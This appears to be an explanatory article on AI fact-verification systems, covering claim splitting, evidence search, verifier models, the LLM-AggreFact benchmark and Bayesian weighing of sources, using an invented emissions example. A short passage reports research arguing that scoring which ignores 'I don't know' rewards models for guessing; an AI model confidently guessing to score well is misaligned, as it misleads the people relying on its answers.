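# Verification-based reasoning systems: how AI checks claims, weighs sources and reaches conclusions that can be audited

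## What is a verification-based reasoning system?

A verification-based reasoning system is an AI system that checks an answer before presenting it. It splits the answer into individual statements, looks for evidence for and against each, weighs the sources, and gives a conclusion with a record of how it got there. Most such systems use large language models, programs that generate text, both to draft the answer and to judge it. Automated fact-checkers are also verification-based systems, but they start from a statement somebody else has made. Research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, count to the extent that they check what they write. In plain generation, by contrast, a model answers without a separate checking step.

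An invented case shows the difference. Someone asks whether the Harwick plant cut its emissions by 30% in 2025. The plant's owner announced a 30% cut in a statement, which two newspapers reprinted. The environmental regulator published its own figures, which show a fall of 8%.

Plain generation might produce: "Yes, the Harwick plant cut its emissions by 30% in 2025, as several newspapers reported." The sentence reads well, but the reader can do little except believe or doubt it. A verified answer might be: "Probably not. The 30% figure comes from a company statement, which two newspapers reprinted. The regulator's figures for the same year show a fall of 8%." Each part would link to the passage that supports it.

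The verified answer could still be wrong, perhaps because the regulator counts only carbon dioxide and the company counted every pollutant. But a reader who suspects this knows which two documents to check.

### Claims, evidence and verdicts

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and that someone can check on its own. The last condition excludes statements that are unclear without their surrounding text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses standalone propositions, which it defines as declarative sentences that a reader can interpret knowing only the time of speaking. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because the reader can't tell who "he" is, but "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" does. Similarly, "it cut them by 30%" has to become "the Harwick plant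 cut its emissions by 30% in 2025" before anyone can check it.

A source is whatever the information comes from, such as a document, a dataset or a person. Evidence is information that is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. The company's statement is weak evidence, since a company is somewhat more likely to announce a 30% cut if it has made one. The newspaper reprints add almost nothing, because the papers would have run the same text whether or not the number was right.

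A verifier is a model, program or person that judges whether a claim or answer is right or supported. Some verifiers are much more reliable than others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, places proof assistants at the strong end. These programs check a mathematical proof step by step and give the same result every time. Near the weak end, the survey cites ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, whose developers reported that GPT-4, used as its own evaluator, could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones. Harwick needs both kinds of judgment. A program can establish that 8 is less than 30, but a person or model has to decide whether the two numbers measure the same emissions.

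The verdict is the system's conclusion on a claim, such as supported, refuted or undecided, often with a probability attached.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

In its first phase of training, called pretraining, a language model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. To answer a question, it produces a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats, without looking up any facts.

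Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, analysed which errors to expect from pretraining. A model learns grammar and spelling because their patterns recur throughout the training text, but it has little to go on for a stranger's birthday, which follows no pattern and may appear once or never. They showed mathematically that, in an idealised setting, the error rate on such facts after pretraining should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Because the model has learned grammar, it states the wrong dates as fluently as the right ones.

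In the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Later training reduces such errors, but the researchers argue that it also preserves some of them, because most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

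Models have improved a good deal since then, and the problem is smaller but still exists. In late 2026, the leading model on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. Wrong answers therefore make up more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, and it declines or gives a partial answer to the rest. Other models are more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right.

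The Harwick figure is the kind of one-off detail that causes trouble. It may also be too recent for the model to know. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that pretraining gives a model knowledge only up to a fixed cutoff date.

Retrieval deals with part of this by fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers, so the model can take the number from a page instead of reconstructing it from memory. But the search can introduce new errors. If it returns the two newspapers and misses the regulator, the model will answer "30%" and cite a real article that contains the figure. Some questions also have no answer on any page. Kalai and his co-authors give unlisted birthdays as an example.

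A system can provide many links without doing much checking. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared how often chatbots cited web pages with how often they were right about the news. Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often, in 84.7% of its responses, but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited pages in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85.0% of the time.

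### Three meanings of "verified"

When people call a claim "verified", they can mean at least three things: that a given text supports it, that independent sources agree on it, or that it is true.

Rashkin and colleagues test whether a passage P supports a statement s by asking whether an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The passage need not contain the statement word for word. For example, a passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the claim about his age at the release, by subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't test whether P itself is correct; they treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to other methods.

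The claim that the Harwick plant cut its emissions by 30% passes this test three times, because the company's statement and each newspaper support it. But if the regulator's figures are right, the claim is false. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes the general case, in which a wrong answer can have a correct citation because the cited document contains false information. It also notes that researchers usually evaluate citations by checking whether the cited document implies the statement. A good score therefore shows that the document supports the statement, but not that the statement is true.

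Agreement between independent sources is a stronger condition. Sources are independent when their information was collected separately, so that their errors are unrelated. An evidence root is the original observation, document or statement on which later reports are based. The three documents behind the 30% figure are not independent, because they share one root, which is whatever the company's press office wrote.

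This is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used a program to detect near-duplicate text in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many articles' near-copies were missing from the sample. Wire stories, shared ownership and syndication explained most of the copying.

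Even when independent sources agree on a claim, it can be false. Metales and colleagues point out that separate outlets can coordinate on the same falsehood without copying one another, and two honest measurements can both be off. A claim can also be true although no available text supports it. Because a system has direct access only to texts and data, it has to infer whether a claim is true, with more or less confidence, from what supports the claim, what contradicts it and where each piece of evidence came from.

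### From claim to verdict

Early work on automated fact-checking divided the task into three steps, which were identifying a claim, retrieving evidence and giving a verdict. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) describes this framework as still guiding research. A system that has to handle conflicting sources and leave a record needs a few more steps. It usually splits the text into claims, searches for evidence, judges whether the evidence supports each claim, weighs the sources, combines the findings and reports the result, in roughly that order.

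Suppose the draft answer reads "The Harwick plant, which cut its emissions by 30% in 2025, is on course for its 2030 target." The sentence contains two claims, and different documents are relevant to each. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the language model itself splits text into sub-claims, which then serve as the plan for every later step.

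The search has to look for evidence against a claim as well as for it. This is hard because searching for a claim's own wording tends to return pages that repeat it. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". The sentence that refutes it, "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", never mentions Fiji. Searching for "Harwick 30% cut" will likewise find the company and those who reprint its claim. Finding the regulator's table takes a different query, based on who else would have measured the plant's emissions.

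A verifier then compares each passage with the claim and labels it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or leaving it open. The statement and both reprints support the 30% claim and the regulator's figures contradict it, so a simple count gives three passages for the claim and one against.

When the system weighs the sources, it counts the reprints as part of the company's statement, which leaves one source on each side. The company has an interest in reporting a large number. The regulator has less of one and published its own figures, so the verdict is "probably refuted". If the regulator had published nothing, a careful system might have abstained, meaning that it gave no verdict because the evidence was too weak.

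The last step is to produce the report and its audit trail, a stored record that links the conclusion to the sources, passages, judgments and rules behind it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives a small working example in which a system checks another agent's work on a household budget. The system records every claim with a type of evidence and the exact location where that evidence should be. To check the claim that the savings goal for a house is $20,000, a program compares the number with the stored value. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call, which receives only the claim and the cited content. The claim that the agent had emailed its report failed because the system could not retrieve the cited source. The record keeps rejected claims alongside accepted ones.

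In practice, the system often returns to earlier steps. If it found the regulator's 8% figure, a good system would search for how each party defines "emissions" before reaching a verdict.

### From newsrooms to research agents

Magazines and newspapers employed fact-checkers long before computers could help, mostly to catch errors before publication. Independent organisations that check public statements after they are made appeared in the United States in the early 2000s and spread to other countries in the following decade. Verification software adopted some of fact-checkers' practices, such as the two-source rule, under which a claim needs two independent sources regardless of how many outlets have published it.

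FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset that Thorne and colleagues released in 2018, made claim checking a task that researchers could score. It contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also had to select the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. Under their strict instructions, "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships.

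The team's own system retrieved pages, selected sentences from them and judged the claim against those sentences. It labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, against about 33% for random guessing, and only 31.87% when it also had to supply the correct evidence. Those numbers are long out of date, but the requirement to produce evidence along with the label has lasted. FEVER used Wikipedia as its reference, so its labels record only whether Wikipedia's text supports or contradicts a claim. According to an analysis cited in *CFEVER* (2024), a later Chinese counterpart, 87% of FEVER's claims need only a single Wikipedia page, so few claims involve sources that could disagree.

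Research agents, by contrast, came from efforts to automate report writing. *ViDR* (2026) traces them from STORM, an early system that wrote Wikipedia-style articles from retrieved sources, through open-source projects such as GPT-Researcher to commercial products such as OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds them converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. Their tools can be very simple. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can search the web, fetch a page or stop, and it writes its report from the pages it has collected. The paper names reconciling sources as a main challenge, ahead of finding isolated facts.

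Some of these agents add a reviewer, a second model that criticises the draft. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it confirms that the report matches that evidence but misses earlier errors. A reviewer that received only the Harwick company's statement and two reprints of it would judge the 30% claim well sourced and approve it.

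## How is a text split into claims and tested against a source?

A system has to identify the exact claims in an answer before a verifier can compare them with a source. "The Harwick plant cut its emissions by 30% in 2025" makes two claims, that emissions fell in 2025 and that the fall was 30%. The regulator's 8% figure supports the first and contradicts the second. A verifier that checks the sentence as a whole can only reject it, but checking each claim separately lets the system report that emissions fell, though by much less than the company announced.

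Researchers call this step claim decomposition and the smallest pieces atomic claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) traces the practice to FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring long answers. FActScore breaks an answer into short sentences that each carry one piece of information, checks them against a reference text, and reports the share that the text supports. A model can score well by writing very little, so SAFE, a 2024 successor, sets a target number of facts and marks down answers that fall short. It also added a separate step that replaces pronouns and phrases such as "the company" in claims with names.

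### Making each claim stand alone

Splitting a sentence breaks the links between its parts. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that reports a company's revenue and net income for the fourth quarter of 2025. The date appears only once, so the system has to copy it into both claims. Otherwise the claim about net income could match a figure from any quarter.

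*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a small language model for all five steps of its procedure. The model splits each sentence, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores relations of time, cause and comparison that the split removed, adds background that the claim assumes, and checks that someone could verify the result objectively.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites a sentence before splitting it into claims. The model first checks whether the sentence contains anything checkable. It then rewrites the sentence to stand alone, using the user's question and the two sentences on either side, lists the relations that the claims have to preserve, and extracts the claims. If the context doesn't settle what a pronoun refers to, the model is supposed to report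 that it can't rewrite the sentence.

The first check is needed because not every sentence makes a factual claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) points to examples and hypotheticals, which can unfairly lower a text's score if the system treats them as facts. For instance, the system should not check "Had the plant closed, its emissions would have fallen to zero" by looking for a year of zero emissions.

Evidence, like claims, needs to make sense on its own. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) describes a method for extracting evidence from published fact-checks so that others can reuse it. A sentence taken from an article may contain words like "they" or "that year" that only the previous paragraph explains, so the method adds the missing context.

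### How splitting goes wrong

The most common worry about splitting a text is that a claim will lose a qualifier. Liu and colleagues give the example of a statement that France had a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. One older method splits this into several claims, including "France has population of 64.5 million". A verifier that compares this claim with a total including the overseas departments will reject it, although the original statement was correct.

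Keeping every qualifier inside the claim creates the opposite problem, because one wrong year makes an otherwise correct statement fail. Liu and colleagues try to avoid both problems by storing a core fact with its qualifiers attached as separate items. The Harwick claim would have the core "the Harwick plant cut its emissions" and the qualifiers "by 30%" and "in 2025". The verifier receives the core and qualifiers together but can mark "by 30%" as the part that is wrong.

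A method can also split a text too finely. "Harwick has a plant" and "the plant has emissions" are both true, but nobody needs to check them, and they raise the share of supported claims without telling the reader anything. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, FActScore's method produced about 11 claims from a single sentence, while VeriScore, a later method, produced two or three.

Splitting a sentence into more claims can also cause false rejections, because a sentence passes these tests only if every claim in it is supported. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent. A true sentence split into three claims then passes 86% of the time (0.95³), but one split into 11 passes only 57% of the time (0.95¹¹).

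The third danger is a change of meaning. An answer might correctly state that "the company announced that it had cut emissions by 30%". If the extracted claim leaves out "the company announced", it is probably false. Rewriting can also add material. Liu and colleagues found that VeriScore's claims sometimes contained context that wasn't in the original text.

Such errors are uncommon but not negligible with recent models. Liu and colleagues had two language models judge whether each extracted claim followed from the text it came from. For short biographies, at least 99% of claims did with each of three splitting methods. For harder, more abstract material, the share ranged from 91% to 99%.

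### Does splitting improve the verdict?

The results conflict, seemingly because of the evidence each claim receives. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this on 399 complicated rumours from Twitter, split into 1,169 smaller claims. People labelled each smaller claim as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. A language model then judged each whole rumour.

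The researchers scored the model by macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Without splitting, the model scored 56.4. When each small claim came with its own evidence and its human label, the score rose to 62.7. When the researchers instead repeated all the rumour's evidence after every small claim, the score was 58.7, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On another dataset, where they repeated the evidence in this way and had no human labels, splitting lowered the score by almost 7 points.

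The 6-point gain is a best case because a working system has no human labels. With labels predicted by a model, the score was 59.6 when each claim had its own evidence and 43.4 when it didn't. The model was Qwen3-14B, which is small by current standards, so a stronger one might handle the repeated text better.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, Vinod (2026) found a similar benefit on 300 biomedical claims. Removing the splitting step cut the system's F1 score from 66.7 to 60.3. F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases the system finds. This result fits the findings of Akhter and colleagues, because Vinod's system picks out a separate passage for each small claim.

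Liu and colleagues got the opposite result on short claims that already came with the right evidence. With the larger of two models, checking each claim whole scored 86.2, against 85.9 for their own splitting method and 81.1 for the weakest alternative. With the smaller model, checking claims whole beat their method by about 4 points, partly because one rejected piece was enough to reject the whole claim. The test involved no searching, so splitting could not help find better evidence.

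Splitting therefore looks most useful for long answers and for claims whose parts need different documents. A strong model given the regulator's table could judge the Harwick sentence whole, but splitting it shows the reader which part is wrong. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) offers a compromise, which is to retrieve evidence for the parts of a claim, such as who, what and when, but score that evidence against the full claim.

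### Searching for a claim and its negation

Searching for a claim's own wording tends to find pages that repeat it, so one remedy is to search for the opposite as well. In Biswas and Uzuner's system (*Contradiction to Consensus*, 2026), a language model writes a negated version of each claim. The system searches Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for both versions, keeps the sentences closest in meaning to each, and removes overlaps. A second model reads the remaining sentences and labels the claim, for example as supported or refuted.

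The system can label a claim using each source separately or all of them together. For each source, it reports the label and the model's confidence in it, so a reader can see, for example, that Google's results support a claim while Wikipedia's don't. Confidence tended to be highest when all three sources led to the same label.

Biswas and Uzuner tested five language models on four sets of claims. They report typical relative gains of 2 to 10% from adding the negated search. In their best example, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 60.7%, a relative gain of 10% but an increase of 5.7 percentage points. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy with Google rose in 18, by an average of 1.7 points. With Wikipedia, it rose in only 11.

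The negations themselves may be one reason for the modest gains. For "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight", the model wrote that 95% of it is not, which restates the claim. For the claim that a deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, it wrote that a surplus decreases it, but the two statements could both be true. Another problem is that the system finishes by ranking all the sentences by how closely they resemble the original claim, which favours the repetition the second search was meant to avoid.

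Even a correct negation may not help much when the claim involves a number. The query "The Harwick plant did not cut its emissions by 30%" shares nearly all its words with the company's statement, so it will probably find the same pages. A query that names the regulator is more likely to find different ones.

Adding sources had larger effects, both good and bad, than adding the negation. On AVeriTeC, a set of claims that fact-checkers had investigated, the largest model's accuracy rose from 44.4% with Google alone to 57.4% with all three sources. On LIAR, a set of political statements, all five models did 9 to 12 points worse with the three sources than with Google alone. Medical abstracts are presumably little help in checking a claim about a senator's voting record, and the irrelevant sentences may have distracted the models.

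### Supported, refuted or not enough information

Once the system has a claim and a passage, the verifier judges how they relate. If the passage supports the claim, researchers call the relation textual entailment. *Trust but Verify* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FEVER in which the passage describes Caroline Kennedy as an American author, attorney and diplomat. The passage therefore entails the claim that she is American.

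Most fact-checking systems use the same three labels as FEVER: supported, refuted and not enough information. The 30% claim would get the third label if the source were an article about the Harwick plant's new canteen. Rawte and colleagues also apply that label whenever the verifier's confidence falls below a set level.

Some verifiers only distinguish supported from not supported. That is enough for checking whether a summary is faithful to its source, because an invented detail is a fault whether the source contradicts it or never mentions it. In fact-checking, the difference between contradicting a claim and not mentioning it matters. Vinod's system uses a verifier that estimates the probability that a claim is supported. It treats 80% or more as supported and 25% or less as refuted, and searches the web for the cases in between. But the probability is also low when the source doesn't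 mention the claim. Given only the canteen article, such a system could report that the 30% cut had been refuted when it had found no evidence either way.

The amount of source text a model sees also affects its accuracy. Rawte and colleagues tested four older entailment models on FEVER claims. The best reached 48% accuracy with the full evidence and 39% with only a short extract that another model selected. Both are poor results for a choice among three labels, but the drop shows how an extract can leave out the words needed to judge the claim.

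Numerical claims often need their own check. Saxena and colleagues use a stricter one that compares the value, the unit and the scale separately. This would catch an answer that confuses thousands of tonnes with millions, which a verifier looking for similar wording might miss.

### Small verifiers, general models and decision models

Developers can train a small model only to judge whether a document supports a claim. The best-known example is MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced in 2024. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version learned from 14,000 examples in an existing entailment dataset and 21,000 generated by a much larger language model. Given a document and a claim, this version returns a probability that the document supports the claim.

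Small models are attractive as checkers because a long answer may contain dozens of claims, and checking them all with a large model is expensive. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* (2024) estimated that checking an answer with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as producing it. Running a full test set cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model.

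The alternative is to give a general language model the document and the claim and ask whether the document supports the claim. Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck with 12 general models and found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of them. OpenAI's o1, with these examples, did best. MiniCheck was furthest behind on claims that required combining several facts. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example of this weakness, in which MiniCheck rejected "Water boils at 100C" because the document gave the boiling point as 212F. All of these models are now old.

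Rao and Callison-Burch trained a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It converted the temperature and accepted the claim. But its reasoning also included the false statement that 100C is equivalent to 100F, so a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that every step is sound.

In 2026 several companies released a third kind of verifier, which Hobbs and Hinson (2026) call a decision model in *GauntletScore*. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of possible answers and outputs probabilities instead of text. For Harwick, the question might be "Does this document support the claim that emissions fell by 30%?" and the output might be a 4% probability of "yes". Examples include Bespoke Labs' Nimble, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, TypeSafe's Jev and Liquid AI's d1-ultra. These general tools can also sort requests or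 apply a policy, but they do very well at checking claims. One drawback for auditing is that they don't explain their probabilities.

### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

Developers usually compare these verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims according to whether a given document supports them. The test portion contains 29,320 claims about material including news articles, meeting transcripts, Wikipedia passages and answers written by language models. The verifier is given the document, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can find sources or weigh them against each other. A verifier that accepted the 30% claim after reading the Harwick company's statement would be scored as correct.

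The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Plain accuracy would be misleading. In RAGTruth, the largest dataset, the documents support 92% of the claims, so a program that accepted every claim would have an accuracy of 92% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The leaderboard gives the 11 datasets equal weight in its average, although RAGTruth has 16,371 claims and WiCE, the smallest, has 358. A few WiCE claims can therefore change the average as much as hundreds of RAGTruth claims.

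In mid-November 2026, the five decision models held the top five places, averaging 78.5 to 79.5. GauntletScore, a commercial product that combines several models, scored 79.5 in a test by its makers, Hobbs and Hinson. They put that score's margin of error at about one point either way, which is too wide to rank the leading systems reliably.

The averages combine very different scores on individual datasets. The leading systems score around 90 on REVEAL, which contains reasoning steps written by language models, but only about 60 on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions. On AggreFact-CNN, where the claims are summaries of news articles, they score between 64 and 68. A summary of several sentences may be right except for one detail, and a model that checks the whole summary at once often misses the mistake.

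Most of the claims are also fairly simple to check. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on the benchmark's development set, then sorted the explanations by type of reasoning. Finding a matching passage was by far the most common type. Step-by-step checking appeared in no more than about 0.9% of cases in any dataset. The study probably understates how common harder reasoning is, because it left out the 21% of examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label. Still, a score of 79 mainly measures how well a verifier matches claims to passages, and measures little of its ability to do arithmetic or combine evidence.

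### How much of the error comes from the labels?

A leading verifier scores about 20 points below perfect on LLM-AggreFact, but some of its apparent errors are examples where the label is wrong or reasonable people would disagree. Seo and colleagues ran four language models on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 of LLM-AggreFact's datasets. They looked for examples where a model disagreed with the human label but gave reasoning that three other models, acting as judges, accepted. That left 344 examples for people to inspect.

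The original label was wrong in 117 of these cases and ambiguous in another 159. The model was clearly mistaken in only 68. Wrong and ambiguous labels together made up about 16% of the full set of 1,749.

One ambiguous example depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others were ambiguous because of vague wording, missing context or rounding. If the regulator had reported a fall of 29.6%, for example, annotators could disagree about whether that supports a claim of "30%".

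At least one model disagreed with the label in about 700 examples, and the 276 faulty or ambiguous labels are about 39% of those. They are four-fifths of the 344 cases where the models had argued well, but that share can't be assumed to hold for all of the verifiers' apparent errors.

Cleaning the data had a similar effect on scores. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, o1's macro-F1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4, closing almost half of its gap to a perfect score of 100. MiniCheck gained less, from 73.4 to 81.2, and fell from second place to fifth among the nine verifiers compared.

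These figures could be too high or too low. The team corrected labels only where a language model had objected, which may favour verifiers that reason like those models. But it had already discarded about 42% of the original examples because their claims, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," were unclear on their own, and the full benchmark still contains such claims. A reasonable estimate is that faulty and ambiguous labels account for between a third and a half of the remaining error, but nobody has repeated the exercise with the leading verifiers of late 2026.

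### Equal scores, opposite mistakes

Two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can behave quite differently. Hobbs and Hinson ran a commercial decision model and a general-purpose frontier model on the same sample of 2,992 LLM-AggreFact claims.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
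| General model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

Most of the decision model's mistakes are unsupported claims that it accepts. The general model rejects more of these, but it also rejects about twice as many supported claims.

Which model is better depends on how many of the text's claims are unsupported. In a report with 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, the decision model would, at these rates, miss about three of the 10 and wrongly flag nine good claims. The general model would miss two and wrongly flag 18, so it would catch one more bad claim but raise nine more false alarms. If half of the 100 claims were unsupported, the general model would catch about six more of them than the decision model and raise five more false alarms, which many editors would accept.

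Part of the difference may come from the cutoff for counting a claim as supported, which Hobbs and Hinson set at a probability of 50% or more for both models. A user who wants a stricter decision model can require 70%, which will catch more unsupported claims but also reject more supported ones. The best cutoff depends on what happens to a flagged claim. If a person reviews it, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but if the system deletes it automatically, the reader loses a correct statement and may never know.

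## How are separate findings combined into one verdict?

After a verifier compares each passage with the claim, the system needs a rule for combining the findings into one verdict. It could give all the findings to a language model and ask for a conclusion, count each finding as a vote, or calculate a probability. Calculating a probability has the advantage of showing how much each finding contributed.

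### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3, because 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

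new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 60% of companies that had cut their emissions by 30% would announce it, and 20% of companies that hadn't would claim they had. The Harwick company's statement then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises even odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

The regulator's figure of 8% lowers the odds again. If the regulator is 20 times more likely to publish such a figure when the 30% claim is false than when it is true, the ratio is 1/20. The odds fall from 3 to 0.15, a probability of 0.13. The newspaper reprints have a ratio of about 1, so they leave the odds almost unchanged.

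The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one plant in ten cuts its emissions by 30% in a year, the odds before any evidence are 1/9. The company's statement then raises the probability to only 0.25.

With this method, anyone can remove a piece of evidence and repeat the calculation. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system that does this for each piece of evidence and reports how much the result changes. For Harwick, removing the regulator's figures would raise the probability from 0.13 to 0.75, so a reader who doubts the verdict should check those figures first.

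### Where the ratios come from

The numbers above are invented, and those in working systems often have little more basis. Ideally, the numbers would come from records of how often companies announce cuts they have made and cuts they haven't, but such records rarely exist.

LEAP uses a fixed table instead. A language model reads one piece of evidence at a time and labels how strongly it supports or opposes each possible answer. When several answers can be right, "strong support" means the evidence has a probability of 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.15 if it is wrong, a ratio of about 5.7. The ratio for an exact check by a program can be as high as about 200. Chen and colleagues chose these values before their final tests rather than measuring them. If the model labelled the Harwick company's statement "strong support", the probability would be 0.85 instead of 0.75.

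The exact strength assigned to each piece of evidence may not matter very much. On 60 test questions, LEAP scored 72.8 out of 100 on a composite measure of forecasting, against 65.1 for the same model reading all the evidence at once. Replacing every ratio with its square root, which weakens the evidence, lowered LEAP's score only to 71.8, and squaring every ratio, which strengthens it, lowered the score to 72.1. Leaving out the estimate of the starting odds lowered the score much more, to 64.3.

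Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had less success with explicit ratios. A language model asked directly for a ratio gave values that were too extreme and often favored the wrong outcome. Murphy got better results by asking separately, for each possible outcome, how typical the search results would be on a scale from 0 to 10 if that were the outcome, then dividing one score by the other to get a ratio.

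Even so, the best version scored 65.7 on a scale where always answering "50%" scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. A model that revised its own probability after each search scored 70.4 on the same evidence, and the starting probabilities alone scored 63.1. The best version also needed much weaker ratios, partly because overlapping evidence would otherwise count more than once. Murphy raised each ratio to the power 0.35, which turns a ratio of 3 into about 1.5. That power worked best on the same 80 questions, so the 65.7 is probably slightly too high.

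LEAP's comparison method read everything in one pass, while Murphy's kept a written summary of the evidence and updated it after every search. Both studies tested forecasts more than claims about documents. For now, ease of inspection is a stronger reason to use explicit ratios than accuracy.

Forensic scientists have used likelihood ratios for much longer, to report how strongly evidence such as a fingerprint links a suspect to a crime. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argued that Bayes' rule describes how people should update their own beliefs, but doesn't justify giving one expert's ratio to someone else as if it were a measurement. They said that an expert who does report a ratio should also report how much it depends on the assumptions behind it.

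A fact-checking system could follow this advice by trying a range of values. If the ratio for the Harwick company's statement is anywhere from 1.5 to 10, the probability based on the statement alone is between 0.60 and 0.91. With the regulator's figures included, it is between 0.07 and 0.33. The verdict is therefore "probably not" across the whole range, provided the regulator can be trusted.

### Whether the text says it and whether it is true

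Systems often mix two kinds of uncertainty. It may be unclear whether a document states the claim, for example because the company's statement might refer to the financial year instead of 2025. It may also be unclear whether the document is right, even when it clearly states the claim.

Suppose a verifier is 90% sure that the statement reports a 30% cut in 2025. If it does, the probability of the claim is 0.75, as before. If it doesn't, the statement provides no evidence and the probability stays at 0.5. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.73.

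Asking more models to read the statement could raise the 90% to nearly 100%, but the overall probability would never exceed 0.75, because their answers add no information beyond what the company wrote. A system that treated three models' answers as three pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the odds to 27 to 1 and report a probability of 0.96.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026) point out in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* that LLM-AggreFact labels even a true claim as unsupported if the document doesn't back it up. A verifier's probability on such a test therefore doesn't indicate how likely the claim is to be true.

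### Combining the parts of a claim

A system that splits a claim into parts also has to combine their probabilities. Suppose that, before finding the regulator's figures, it gives "emissions fell" a probability of 0.95 and "emissions fell by 30%" a probability of 0.75. The probability that both are true is 0.75, because emissions that fell by 30% must have fallen. Multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.71, which is too low because the claims aren't independent.

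Emissions that fell by 30% must have fallen, so both parts of the claim are true whenever the second one is, and the combined probability is 0.75. The general rule is to multiply the probability of one part by the probability of the other *given that the first is true*, which here is 0.75 × 1. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.75 would be correct only if the parts were independent.

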